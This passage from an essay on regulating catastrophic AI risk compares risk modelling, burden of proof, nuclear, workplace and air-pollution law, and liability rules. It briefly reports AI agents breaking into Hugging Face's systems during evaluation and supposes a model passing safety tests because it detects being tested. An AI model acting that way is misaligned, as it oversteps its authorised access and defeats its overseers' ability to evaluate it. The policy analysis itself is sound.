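Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to build such models. In the first, which Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, analysts choose representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital's computers, and break each one into steps. They estimate how often somebody starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed at each step, and how much damage it would do. They use historical data for the baseline without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with given test scores would change each number, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from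 their estimates to produce a range for the yearly damage. Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks and found that AI helped attackers across the types of attack they modelled, but for different reasons. For example, it made some attacks possible for less skilled people and sped up others.

The second method, from earlier work by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. The diagram includes both defences and the attacker's abilities. It is meant to be used to calculate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit, which could trigger a pause in deployment or an audit. These networks can't directly represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to attackers, and they grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

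Both methods depend heavily on expert judgement, and they are particularly weak at handling correlations between estimates. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others, so multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as it underestimates the chance that safeguards with a shared weakness all fail. For four steps that each succeed 1 time in 10, the estimate could be a thousand times too low. An error that large could make a system that exceeds the limit appear to meet it, almost wherever the limit is set.

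Checking a risk model's predictions is also difficult. Damage estimates vary widely between reports of past incidents, and the reports often omit whether AI was involved. A baseline of attacks without AI is also becoming harder to establish, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that investigators can't see. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define acceptance criteria for their risks and calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

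Risk models are already useful for comparing safeguards and for finding the step at which an attack is easiest to stop. They can do this even if their estimates of total risk are far off, as long as the errors affect the options in a similar way. But certifying that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 requires the estimate of total risk to be roughly correct, and nobody can yet show this for catastrophic AI risks.

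### Who has to prove it

One objection is that if no test can show whether the residual risk R is below the limit T, requiring R to be below T seems to add nothing to a duty to do one's best.

Under an adequate-safety duty, whether a developer can proceed may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and the evidence about a new model is compatible with any risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The developer can proceed if a regulator has to prove that the risk is too high, but not if the developer has to prove that it is low enough. A best-practice duty would let the developer proceed in either case, provided that it had used the best measures.

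British law puts a similar burden of proof on employers, although it concerns practicability and not the ceiling. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of doing too little must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. When an MP asked the government in 1975 to move this burden to the prosecution, the minister, Harold Walker, refused, noting that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard 1975). The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who know far more about their models than any outsider.

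Under this rule, a company that does not know how likely an accident is will struggle to show that a precaution would have cost too much. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, a 1990 House of Lords case, Lord Jauncey explained that the defendant's case must weigh the likelihood of the risk against the cost of removing it.

Nuclear licensing goes further, since a plant may not operate until the regulator has found it safe. The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1961 Supreme Court case about a company that had permission to build a reactor but not yet to run it. The company was building at its own risk, and the regulator could not consider the money already spent when deciding whether to grant an operating licence. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not justify using a model by arguing that it had already spent too much on training to abandon it.

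The objection is still partly right. With evidence as uncertain as in the example, changing the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would not alter either outcome, because the burden of proof alone decides it. The limit begins to matter as the evidence improves. A developer who could show that the risk was at most 1 in 5,000 would meet the looser limit but not the stricter one. The limit also determines how much evidence developers need to collect. Under the 3/p rule, the looser limit requires about 3,000 trials and the stricter one about 30,000.

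Putting the burden of proof on developers keeps some safe systems out of use. For example, the test would reject a system 78% of the time even if it failed at only half the permitted rate. Whether this is justified depends on how much harm comes from delaying a safe system compared with allowing an unsafe one. A society can usually recover from a delay, though people may die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to find, while some accidents caused by unsafe systems might be irreversible.

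When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. For AI, this would place any system with a credible route to mass deaths near or above the ceiling, even if the route later turned out to be very unlikely. A regulator that adopted this assumption would need a good test of which routes are credible, or it would forbid nearly everything.

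The developer might also relax the standard of proof without admitting it. Lowering the required confidence from 95% to 50% cuts the number of failure-free trials required from about 30,000 to about 6,900, while the published limit stays at 1 in 10,000. The burden of proof therefore protects the public only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as proof and has to explain the decision.

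## What safety regulators do when no known method is good enough

When a regulator has good reason to believe that even the best known measures leave too much risk, as in case 2, it can refuse permission or allow the activity at the lowest level of risk the industry can achieve. It can also set a requirement that no known method meets and leave the industry to invent one, or require best practice at once and return to the remaining risk later. German and American law have used these approaches for a nuclear reactor, factory air, power stations and chemical plants.

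### Refusing permission: the Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, the German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court doubted whether parliament had set clear enough criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the constitutional court.

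Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage required by the "state of science and technology". In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this provision and compared it with two weaker formulas that parliament uses elsewhere.

The weakest formula is "generally accepted rules of technology", meaning methods that practitioners have proved in use. A court can identify these rules by asking what most practitioners think, but they lag behind new developments. The "state of technology" includes newer and more effective methods that may not yet be common. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, adds that experiments must have shown such methods to be suitable for practical use. The "state of science and technology" also includes the latest research from other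 disciplines. Findings by outsiders count in principle as much as the prevailing view, although Marburger would exclude inadequately tested hypotheses.

The strictest formula, in the Atomic Energy Act, can require more than best practice. The other two refer to what engineers can do, while this one also refers to what scientists consider necessary, which engineers may not yet be able to provide. *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums* (Roller 2002), a legal opinion for the German environment ministry, quotes the judges on this possibility. An operator must take the precautions that the newest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, whether or not they are technically feasible today. If nobody can build them yet, the authority may not grant the licence.

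This is an adequate-safety duty, but it does not require zero risk. The judges allowed the authorities to license a plant without absolute certainty that no accident would happen. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still for more serious harm. Their test, which they based on "practical reason", was that the damage must appear practically impossible in the light of science and technology. Citizens have to tolerate any risk that remains. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012) describes this as the court's category of "inescapable residual risks". The judges reasoned that human knowledge is always provisional, so requiring complete certainty would rule out most technology.

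Marburger objected that this test, read literally, did not let authorities consider cost. An event that nobody can rule out is possible, however unlikely, and engineers can almost always make a plant safer if cost doesn't matter. He asked whether danger begins at a probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million per plant each year, and concluded that only a value judgement could settle it. In this borderline zone, he wanted authorities to weigh the gain in safety against the cost and to count the risks of doing without the technology, such as an inadequate energy supply. But he agreed that cost was irrelevant to a clear danger, and that the state must not admit a new technology until people can adequately control its risks. He and the court therefore disagreed about the last small reductions in risk, but on either view a plant that fell far short of adequate safety could not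 be licensed.

In practice, whether a nuclear plant can get a licence depends heavily on which accidents the authorities count. German regulators long required operators to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of accidents. They considered others, including aircraft crashes and some sequences of events that could melt the reactor core, too improbable to include. If an authority classifies an accident as residual risk, an operator can get a licence without being able to control it.

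The Federal Administrative Court narrowed this loophole in its 1985 ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl. It held that the necessary precautions extend to harm that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out, and that authorities must consider theoretical calculations as well as engineering experience. Authorities may not simply adopt the prevailing scientific opinion, though they need not follow every isolated one. Roller concludes that precautions against improbable events such as core meltdowns are among the conditions for a licence. Some state authorities still disagreed when he wrote.

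The Kalkar reactor was technically ready for nuclear commissioning in early summer 1986 but still needed licences, according to Morgenstern's *Kalkar Nuclear Power Plant (SNR-300)* (1987). After the Chernobyl disaster that April, the state's technology minister ordered a new assessment of the reactor's safety, according to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*. The state never authorised the reactor to start. The Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nuclear Energy Plan Shelved* reports that the federal government abandoned the project in March 1991, after spending $2.6 billion.

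Kalkar is weaker evidence for the refusal rule than its fame suggests. The judges announced the rule while upholding the law that authorized the reactor's permit, and they didn't find the reactor unsafe. A project history, *The Fast Breeder SNR 300 in the Ups and Downs of its History*, attributes the cancellation to a political decision by the state's governing party to abandon nuclear energy. The case does show that a state can refuse a finished and very expensive plant, and that the plant's backers then lose their money.

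Withdrawing permission from plants already in use proved harder. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a German government commission found that the risk of nuclear power had not changed, but that people now recognised large accidents as a real possibility. Parliament closed eight reactors that August and set closing dates for the others between 2015 and the end of 2022. Kersten points out the paradox that Germany considered nuclear power too risky to keep but acceptable for another decade.

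### Permitting the lowest feasible exposure: benzene and cotton dust

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on toxic substances in the workplace. It must choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working life of exposure.

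Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and widely used in industry, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many deaths the change would prevent. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and to set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). No opinion won a majority, but Justice Stevens's plurality opinion became the working rule. Under that rule, OSHA must first show that the existing exposure creates a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour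 significant. The opinion also held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, a point the D.C. Circuit later applied to air pollution in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

OSHA then made the missing estimate and readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It calculated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure at the new limit would cause 10. The remaining risk, 1 in 100 over a working life, was ten times the risk that Stevens had given as an example of one that might be significant. OSHA did not set a lower limit because it did not consider one feasible.

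Textile companies tried to add a cost-benefit test in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can permanently disable workers. For yarn making, the companies proposed a limit of 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, at which OSHA expected a quarter of workers to have at least early symptoms. Unions wanted 100. OSHA chose 200 because it judged that the industry lacked the technology to reach 100, and it acknowledged that some workers would still become ill.

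Justice Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, upheld OSHA's limit. He read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits, putting workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA therefore didn't have to show that each reduction in dust was worth its cost. That makes the duty stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable" test. The mills later complied for less than OSHA had forecast, partly by replacing old machines with faster and cleaner ones.

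Under the two rulings, OSHA may act only if the risk is significant, and must then require the industry to reduce it as far as feasible. If a significant risk remains, the factory stays open and its workers bear that risk. In the model's terms, OSHA uses a risk limit to decide whether to regulate and a best-practice duty to decide how strictly.

### Setting the requirement anyway: Union Electric

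The Clean Air Act of 1970 required each American state to write a plan for meeting national air quality standards, generally within three years of the plan's approval. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide emissions from the Union Electric Company's three coal-fired power stations around St Louis. The company obtained temporary exemptions from the state and local authorities. When the EPA notified the company in 1974 that it was exceeding the limits, the company asked a court to review the plan, arguing that it could not comply for economic and technological reasons.

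The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976). As the D.C. Circuit later explained, the Act said that the EPA "shall" approve a state plan that met eight criteria. None of them mentioned feasibility, so the EPA could not reject a plan because a company was unable to comply. Justice Marshall described the requirements as "technology-forcing", because Congress intended them to make companies develop equipment that might seem impossible when the limit was set. A Senate report on the Act stated that existing sources "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

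After the ruling, the company could still ask the state for a more lenient plan or another temporary exemption. Justice Powell agreed with the result but warned that shutting off a city's electricity could do more harm to health than the polluted air. A threat of closure is less convincing when a regulator would find it so hard to carry out. Congress extended the national deadlines in 1977.

Scrubbers, which spray exhaust gas with a substance such as limestone to remove sulphur dioxide, were unreliable in the early 1970s. Union Electric had tried an early one at its Meramec station and given up. Manufacturers and operators then learned to prevent clogging and corrosion, and scrubbers became standard equipment. The later dispute over Maritsa East 2 was about whether a plant should remove 97% of its sulphur dioxide or slightly more.

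Labadie, the largest of the three Union Electric plants in the case, came to rely on low-sulphur coal and ran without scrubbers for decades. This was possible because the law limited emissions rather than requiring scrubbers. The plants in the most famous technology-forcing case therefore owed little of their improvement to scrubbers, the technology the law is credited with forcing.

Inventors of scrubbers also began with advantages. Chemists knew that limestone reacts with sulphur dioxide, engineers had built prototypes, and they could check whether a new design worked with an instrument in the chimney. Equipment makers could expect a large market once the law took effect. The hard part was making the reaction work reliably and cheaply in a power station. A legal deadline is less likely to produce a solution when nobody knows whether one exists.

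### Best practice first and the remaining risk later: section 112

Section 112 of the same Act covers hazardous air pollutants. Its 1970 version required the EPA to set emission limits that gave the public "an ample margin of safety". In effect, the EPA tried to meet this adequate-safety duty with a best-practice rule, and the dispute that followed lasted more than a decade.

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1975 the EPA could not identify a safe level of exposure and saw two ways to read the law. It could prohibit all emissions, which might close the whole industry, or it could require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available technology. It chose the second reading for cases where the cost of closure would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk, and issued limits on that basis in 1976.

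The EPA estimated that uncontrolled emissions caused from less than one to twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around the plants. The limits would cut emissions by 95%, leaving at most about one case a year. For an average resident, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 4.6 million, or about 1 in 66,000 over 70 years. People close to the plants would have faced a higher risk. The EPA never stated whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

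An environmental group sued the EPA and settled when the agency agreed to propose tighter limits and a long-term goal of zero emissions. The EPA published the proposal in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew it in 1985. It considered some of the costs unreasonable and found no technology that had consistently kept emissions below the existing limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal. A three-judge panel sided with the EPA, as ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986) summarises, but the full court reheard the case and unanimously reversed the result in 1987.

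The NRDC argued that, without a known safe level, the EPA had to require zero emissions. Judge Bork, writing for the D.C. Circuit, disagreed, reasoning that "safe" does not mean "free of risk" and that people routinely accept some danger when they drive or breathe city air. The EPA said a zero limit for such pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking and oil refining. Bork did not believe that Congress could have intended this without any member mentioning it.

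The EPA lost as well, because it had made technology its main consideration when the law gave priority to health. When a judge asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. By that reasoning, any level of danger could count as safe if nobody knew how to reduce it at a bearable cost.

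The court required the EPA to set the limit in two steps. The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, considering only health. If no level of emissions was acceptable, the limit had to be zero. The EPA could consider cost and technology only in the second step, when it added a margin of safety in case its estimates were wrong. It could then set the limit below the acceptable level, as far as technology allowed. The EPA could therefore use what was feasible for industry to justify a stricter limit than safety required, but never a looser one.

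The ruling left the EPA to decide what "acceptable" meant. According to Travis (1988), benzene was the first carcinogen the agency then regulated under the Act, and it began by proposing four different values for acceptable risk. Under the final rule, in 1989, a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was normally acceptable. The EPA would then try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost into account.

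These are lifetime risks, while the British limits in the last section are yearly, so these are much stricter than they look. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year over 70 years, while HSE's ceiling for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year.

By then Congress was losing patience. In twenty years the EPA had set limits for only seven hazardous pollutants. Almost every substance it had listed was a carcinogen with no known safe level, so each new listing raised the prospect of a ban. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blame much of the delay on disputes over which factors the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable.

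Congress reversed the order in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to begin with technology-based limits for each industry. The minimum strictness of these limits, called the floor, is based on the plants with the lowest emissions. Existing plants must match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five in an industry with fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must do as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can't use cost to justify relaxing the floor, but it considers cost when deciding whether to set stricter limits.

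The EPA first bases an industry's limits on best practice, then applies a test of adequate safety. Within eight years of setting the limits, it must examine the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the EPA must decide whether the limits give the public an ample margin of safety and tighten them if they don't.

In 2008, the same court decided a second case between the NRDC and the EPA, which concerned the meaning of the 1 in a million figure. The EPA had reviewed plants that make synthetic organic chemicals and left their limits unchanged, after finding that the highest remaining lifetime risk was about 1 in 10,000. The NRDC argued that the EPA had to reduce the risk below 1 in a million. The judges disagreed. They held that when the risk exceeds that figure, the EPA must decide whether to tighten its limits, but the figure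 does not set the level of those limits. Because Congress had preserved the 1989 approach, the EPA could accept a risk a hundred times higher. The judges also allowed the EPA to rely on emissions data that companies had supplied voluntarily.

The EPA often carried out these reviews years late. Environmental groups sued repeatedly, and in 2017 a federal court in Washington ordered the agency to complete overdue reviews for more than 30 industries. In the meantime, people living near the plants bore the remaining risk, although the technology-based limits had already cut emissions substantially. The two-stage system was far more productive than the one it replaced, but the EPA could postpone the safety reviews more easily than the technology-based limits.

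A risk review can be wrong even when it is done on time. In 2016 the EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, which these plants emit, was a much more potent carcinogen than it had assumed. It then reassessed the industry, whose limits it had left unchanged in 2006, and tightened those limits in 2024. The EPA chose to do this second review, since it reads the Act as requiring only one risk review for each industry.

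The Act also allows the president to exempt a plant for up to two years at a time after determining that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption serves national security. In July 2025 President Trump granted exemptions to a group of chemical plants covered by the 2024 rule, which left people living nearby exposed to the risk that had prompted the EPA to tighten the limits.

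### Who bears the shortfall

| Answer | Cases | What happens if the best methods fall short | Who bears the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission | Kalkar | The activity does not start | Nobody bears the risk; investors, taxpayers and would-be users bear the cost |
| Lowest feasible level | Benzene, cotton dust | The activity continues | Workers |
| Set the requirement anyway | Union Electric | The operator must find a solution or close | The public until the deadline or any extension ends, then the operator |
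| Best practice, then a risk review | Section 112 | The activity continues until the review | Neighbours until the review; afterwards the operator must remove any risk the regulator finds unacceptable |

Strict liability makes an operator pay for harm even if it took every precaution. This can shift some of the loss to the operator after the harm occurs, but it does not change who is exposed to the danger.

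Kalkar offers the closest physical comparison with frontier AI. In both cases, a few organisations build large, expensive systems, and a serious accident could harm people who had no say. The German rule that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows also suits a technology that might cause a catastrophe. But an AI regulator would have to act earlier than the German authorities did. A reactor that never starts is harmless, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still evaluating them. A licence that covered only a model's release would come too late to prevent such an incident, so it would also have to cover testing and perhaps training. Refusing a licence early would also cost the developer less, because it would not yet have paid for the finished system.

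The test of practical impossibility is harder to transfer to AI, because nobody can list the possible accidents of a general-purpose model as engineers could for a reactor. A regulator that strictly applied the Wyhl ruling on unconfirmed harms to highly capable AI might have to refuse almost every application, but if it classed loss of control as a residual risk because the evidence was thin, it could approve almost any.

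The workplace approach suits AI harms that are frequent and countable, such as successful prompt injections. A regulator could require developers to reduce them as far as current methods allow without first agreeing on an acceptable number. The approach suits catastrophes much less well, partly because they lack a track record. OSHA could calculate the risk of benzene because many exposed workers had already died of leukaemia, but a regulator that had to prove a significant risk of an unprecedented AI disaster might never be able to act. The harm that remains under the limit also differs. A 1 in 100 lifetime risk for each of 1,000 benzene workers means about ten deaths, spread over decades. A 1 in 100 risk of one accident that kills everybody gives each person the same odds of dying, but nobody would survive to learn from it and lower the limit.

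Technology forcing is appealing for AI because developers have the money and researchers to look for better methods, and a firm requirement would reward them for finding one. It would also counter best-practice duties, which tend to discourage invention. But a developer facing a deadline like the one for sulphur dioxide might produce a safeguard that passed every test only because the model detected that it was being tested. Waiting for a better method while the system is in use is also more dangerous if one accident could be irreversible. A regulator could avoid that danger by keeping the system out of use until the method existed, but this would amount to refusing permission and allowing the developer to reapply.

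In one respect, section 112's two-stage approach best fits the present state of knowledge, because a regulator can demand good safeguards now while scientists are still learning to measure the risk. The floor would be easy to calculate for any safeguard with measurable results. Because there are so few frontier AI companies, section 112's formula would set the floor at the average performance of the five best, and developers could not lower it by arguing that it costs too much to meet.

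The weakness of the EPA's timetable is the eight-year wait before the second stage. A system with the residual risk in case 2, 1 in 1,000 a year, would have about a 0.8% chance of a catastrophic accident during those eight years, even if the review came on time. A late limit still helps with a carcinogen, because the harm builds up through exposure, but it would be useless after a single irreversible accident. AI systems also change so much in eight years that the regulator would be reviewing models nobody used any more. For AI, the second stage would make more sense before each substantial increase in capability than after a fixed number of years.

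An AI regulator would also lack the tools that let the EPA estimate how many cancers a given tonnage of emissions would cause. Even those tools are crude. The D.C. Circuit noted that the usual method draws a straight line from the effects of high doses to those of low ones, and that the result may have "no relationship to reality" at a given point. The court still required the EPA to make an expert judgement about what risk was acceptable, and did not let it rely on the best available technology instead. An AI regulator under a similar duty could not use poor estimates as a reason to avoid that judgement.

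## Liability of a developer who took every known precaution

Regulators try to prevent harm, but courts usually learn of a danger only when victims seek compensation from the company responsible. Most of these claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, so a developer who took every known precaution has a strong defence. Victims in case 2, where the best measures aren't good enough, may get nothing unless they can use a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

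### Industry custom

In March 1928, two tugs towed barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and a gale then sank a barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found that if the tugs had had radio receivers, their crews would have heard the weather warnings in time to take shelter. Only one towing company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner of these two had followed industry custom.

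In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the finding against the tug owner, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Later courts often quote the passage. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) lists an Ohio appeal court that quoted it in a 1999 train derailment case.

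A developer that used the weak common package in case 3 could lose for the same reason. An American court can hold a whole industry to a precaution that only a few firms take, even if no regulator has recognised it. The ruling helps victims much less in case 2, because Hand blamed the owner for not supplying the tugs with cheap, fairly reliable radio receivers that already existed, and did not expect the owner to develop new technology.

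### The Hand formula

Hand later gave a test for which precautions a company owes. A barge had broken loose and sunk in January 1944 while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises the rule, a party that omits the precaution is liable if

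B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce the probability without removing it, so the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $100 million. A $10 million safeguard would halve that chance and so prevent $50 million of expected loss. The developer has a duty to adopt the safeguard because it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

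A developer that has taken every known precaution may still leave a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that costs victims $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $50 million. If no further measure exists, the developer has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the remaining risk and cannot recover their losses from the developer by suing for negligence.

The same can happen when a further measure does exist but costs too much. Hand's test would not require a second safeguard that removed the remaining risk for $80 million, because it would prevent only $50 million of expected loss. Britain's gross disproportion test is stricter. If a court used a factor of 10, the upper value that HSE once mentioned, the developer would have to spend up to $500 million to prevent the same loss.

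Courts seldom have the numbers to apply the formula literally, and for catastrophic AI risks nobody has them. If the evidence is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, halving that probability prevents between $50,000 and $500 million of expected loss. The $10 million safeguard could therefore cost far more than the loss it prevents, or far less. A court would probably ask instead what careful developers do, which is close to a best-practice duty.

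### Can release itself be negligent?

Hand's formula could also apply to the decision to release a system. The precaution is then to withhold the system, and the burden is everything the developer and the public would lose without it.

Suppose releasing the system in the example is worth $2 billion. The remaining expected loss is $50 million, so release is reasonable. If the best safeguards left a 1 in 20 chance of the disaster, the expected loss would be $5 billion and release would be negligent. But it wouldn't breach a best-practice duty, because the developer would have used the best safeguards available.

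But the formula is a weak substitute for a risk limit. It would let a developer go ahead with a system worth $2 billion despite an almost 1 in 50 chance of a $100 billion disaster. If that is a yearly chance, it is almost 200 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 used in the three cases, and the formula would allow even more risk for a more valuable system.

Courts are also reluctant to ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. It is much easier for a jury to determine whether the developer switched on a known filter than to decide whether the world would be better off without the model. Supplying something can itself be negligent, as when an owner lends a car to a drunk driver, but in that case the danger comes from one obviously unfit user.

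Florida is making a broader version of this argument against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General alleges a "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world". According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. In September 2026 it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company paused training its most capable models after this request until it had additional safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

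### A reasonable alternative design

Victims can also argue that a product's design was defective. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise American case law and strongly influence judges, proposed a test for this in 1998. Under this test, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Many states require victims to show such an alternative, though some also let them rely on what consumers expect.

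Victims in case 3 could point to a competitor's model with better safeguards, but victims in case 2 could point only to a less capable model, if that counts as a safer design. The comparison would probably fail if the less capable model could not do the same work. In the 1970s, a federal appeals court refused to judge a Volkswagen van by the standards of an ordinary car after injured passengers argued that a car would have protected them better.

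The Institute allows a court to find a few products defective even without an alternative design, because they are so dangerous and nearly useless. Its example is an exploding joke cigar. This exception doesn't easily fit frontier models because they are too useful, even if their risks are far greater.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 extends this liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older products.

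The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the usual practice of the industry. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that its competitors were also unaware of the defect.

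The new Directive also makes the defence harder to use for a product that the manufacturer still controls. The defence fails if scientists could have discovered the defect at any time during that control, even if they could not have discovered it on the day of release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and keeps updating it must therefore keep up with new research on how such models fail.

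Member states can exclude the defence. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A state may also introduce a new exclusion for a specific category of products if the exclusion serves the public interest and is proportionate. A government could use this power to make AI developers liable for defects that nobody could have found.

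The defence covers a producer who did not know of a defect, but not one who knew of it and could not fix it. The English High Court applied this rule in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the British law that implemented the 1985 directive. More than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even when nobody could remove it.

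Frontier developers would have the same difficulty with many of their best-known problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that people might circumvent its safeguards. After such a warning, a developer could hardly claim that circumvention was undiscoverable. It might still use the defence for a kind of failure that no researcher had thought of.

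The victims must first show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A developer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a model that resists every attack, just as nobody expects a kitchen knife that can't cut. In the blood case, the judge held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood and that whether the infection was avoidable was irrelevant. Later English judges have disagreed that avoidability is irrelevant. The new Directive's preamble gives victims some help by stating that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

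Even a successful claim covers only part of the possible damage. The Directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its losses from the July breach. The agents in that breach were also running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

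In American law, blasting with explosives is the standard example of an activity that carries strict liability. Section 519 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* imposes it on anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. Fiveable, a study guide, paraphrases them:

- a high degree of risk
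- the likelihood that any harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the location is
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

A developer that took every known precaution but still left some risk nearly fits the strict liability factor that asks whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Its best answer to a negligence claim, that nobody could have done more, is therefore also evidence for strict liability.

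Strict liability cases often turn on whether reasonable care could have made the activity safe. *Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016), a chapter in a legal handbook, describes how many courts reject strict liability once they conclude that due care could reduce the danger. In 2005 a federal judge in Nebraska rejected it in a dispute over emissions from an industrial plant because the record contained no evidence that careful management would fail to control them. A note by the Illinois Courts lists the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, among the activities that judges have declined to call abnormally dangerous. Courts have become more willing to assume that care is enough, sometimes without much evidence.

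Proving that reasonable care could not have removed a risk might not establish strict liability. Justice Pearson, concurring in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a case about a natural gas explosion, wrote that a high risk of great harm is not enough. Pearson would have refused to impose strict liability for the gas pipeline even if reasonable care could not have removed the risk.

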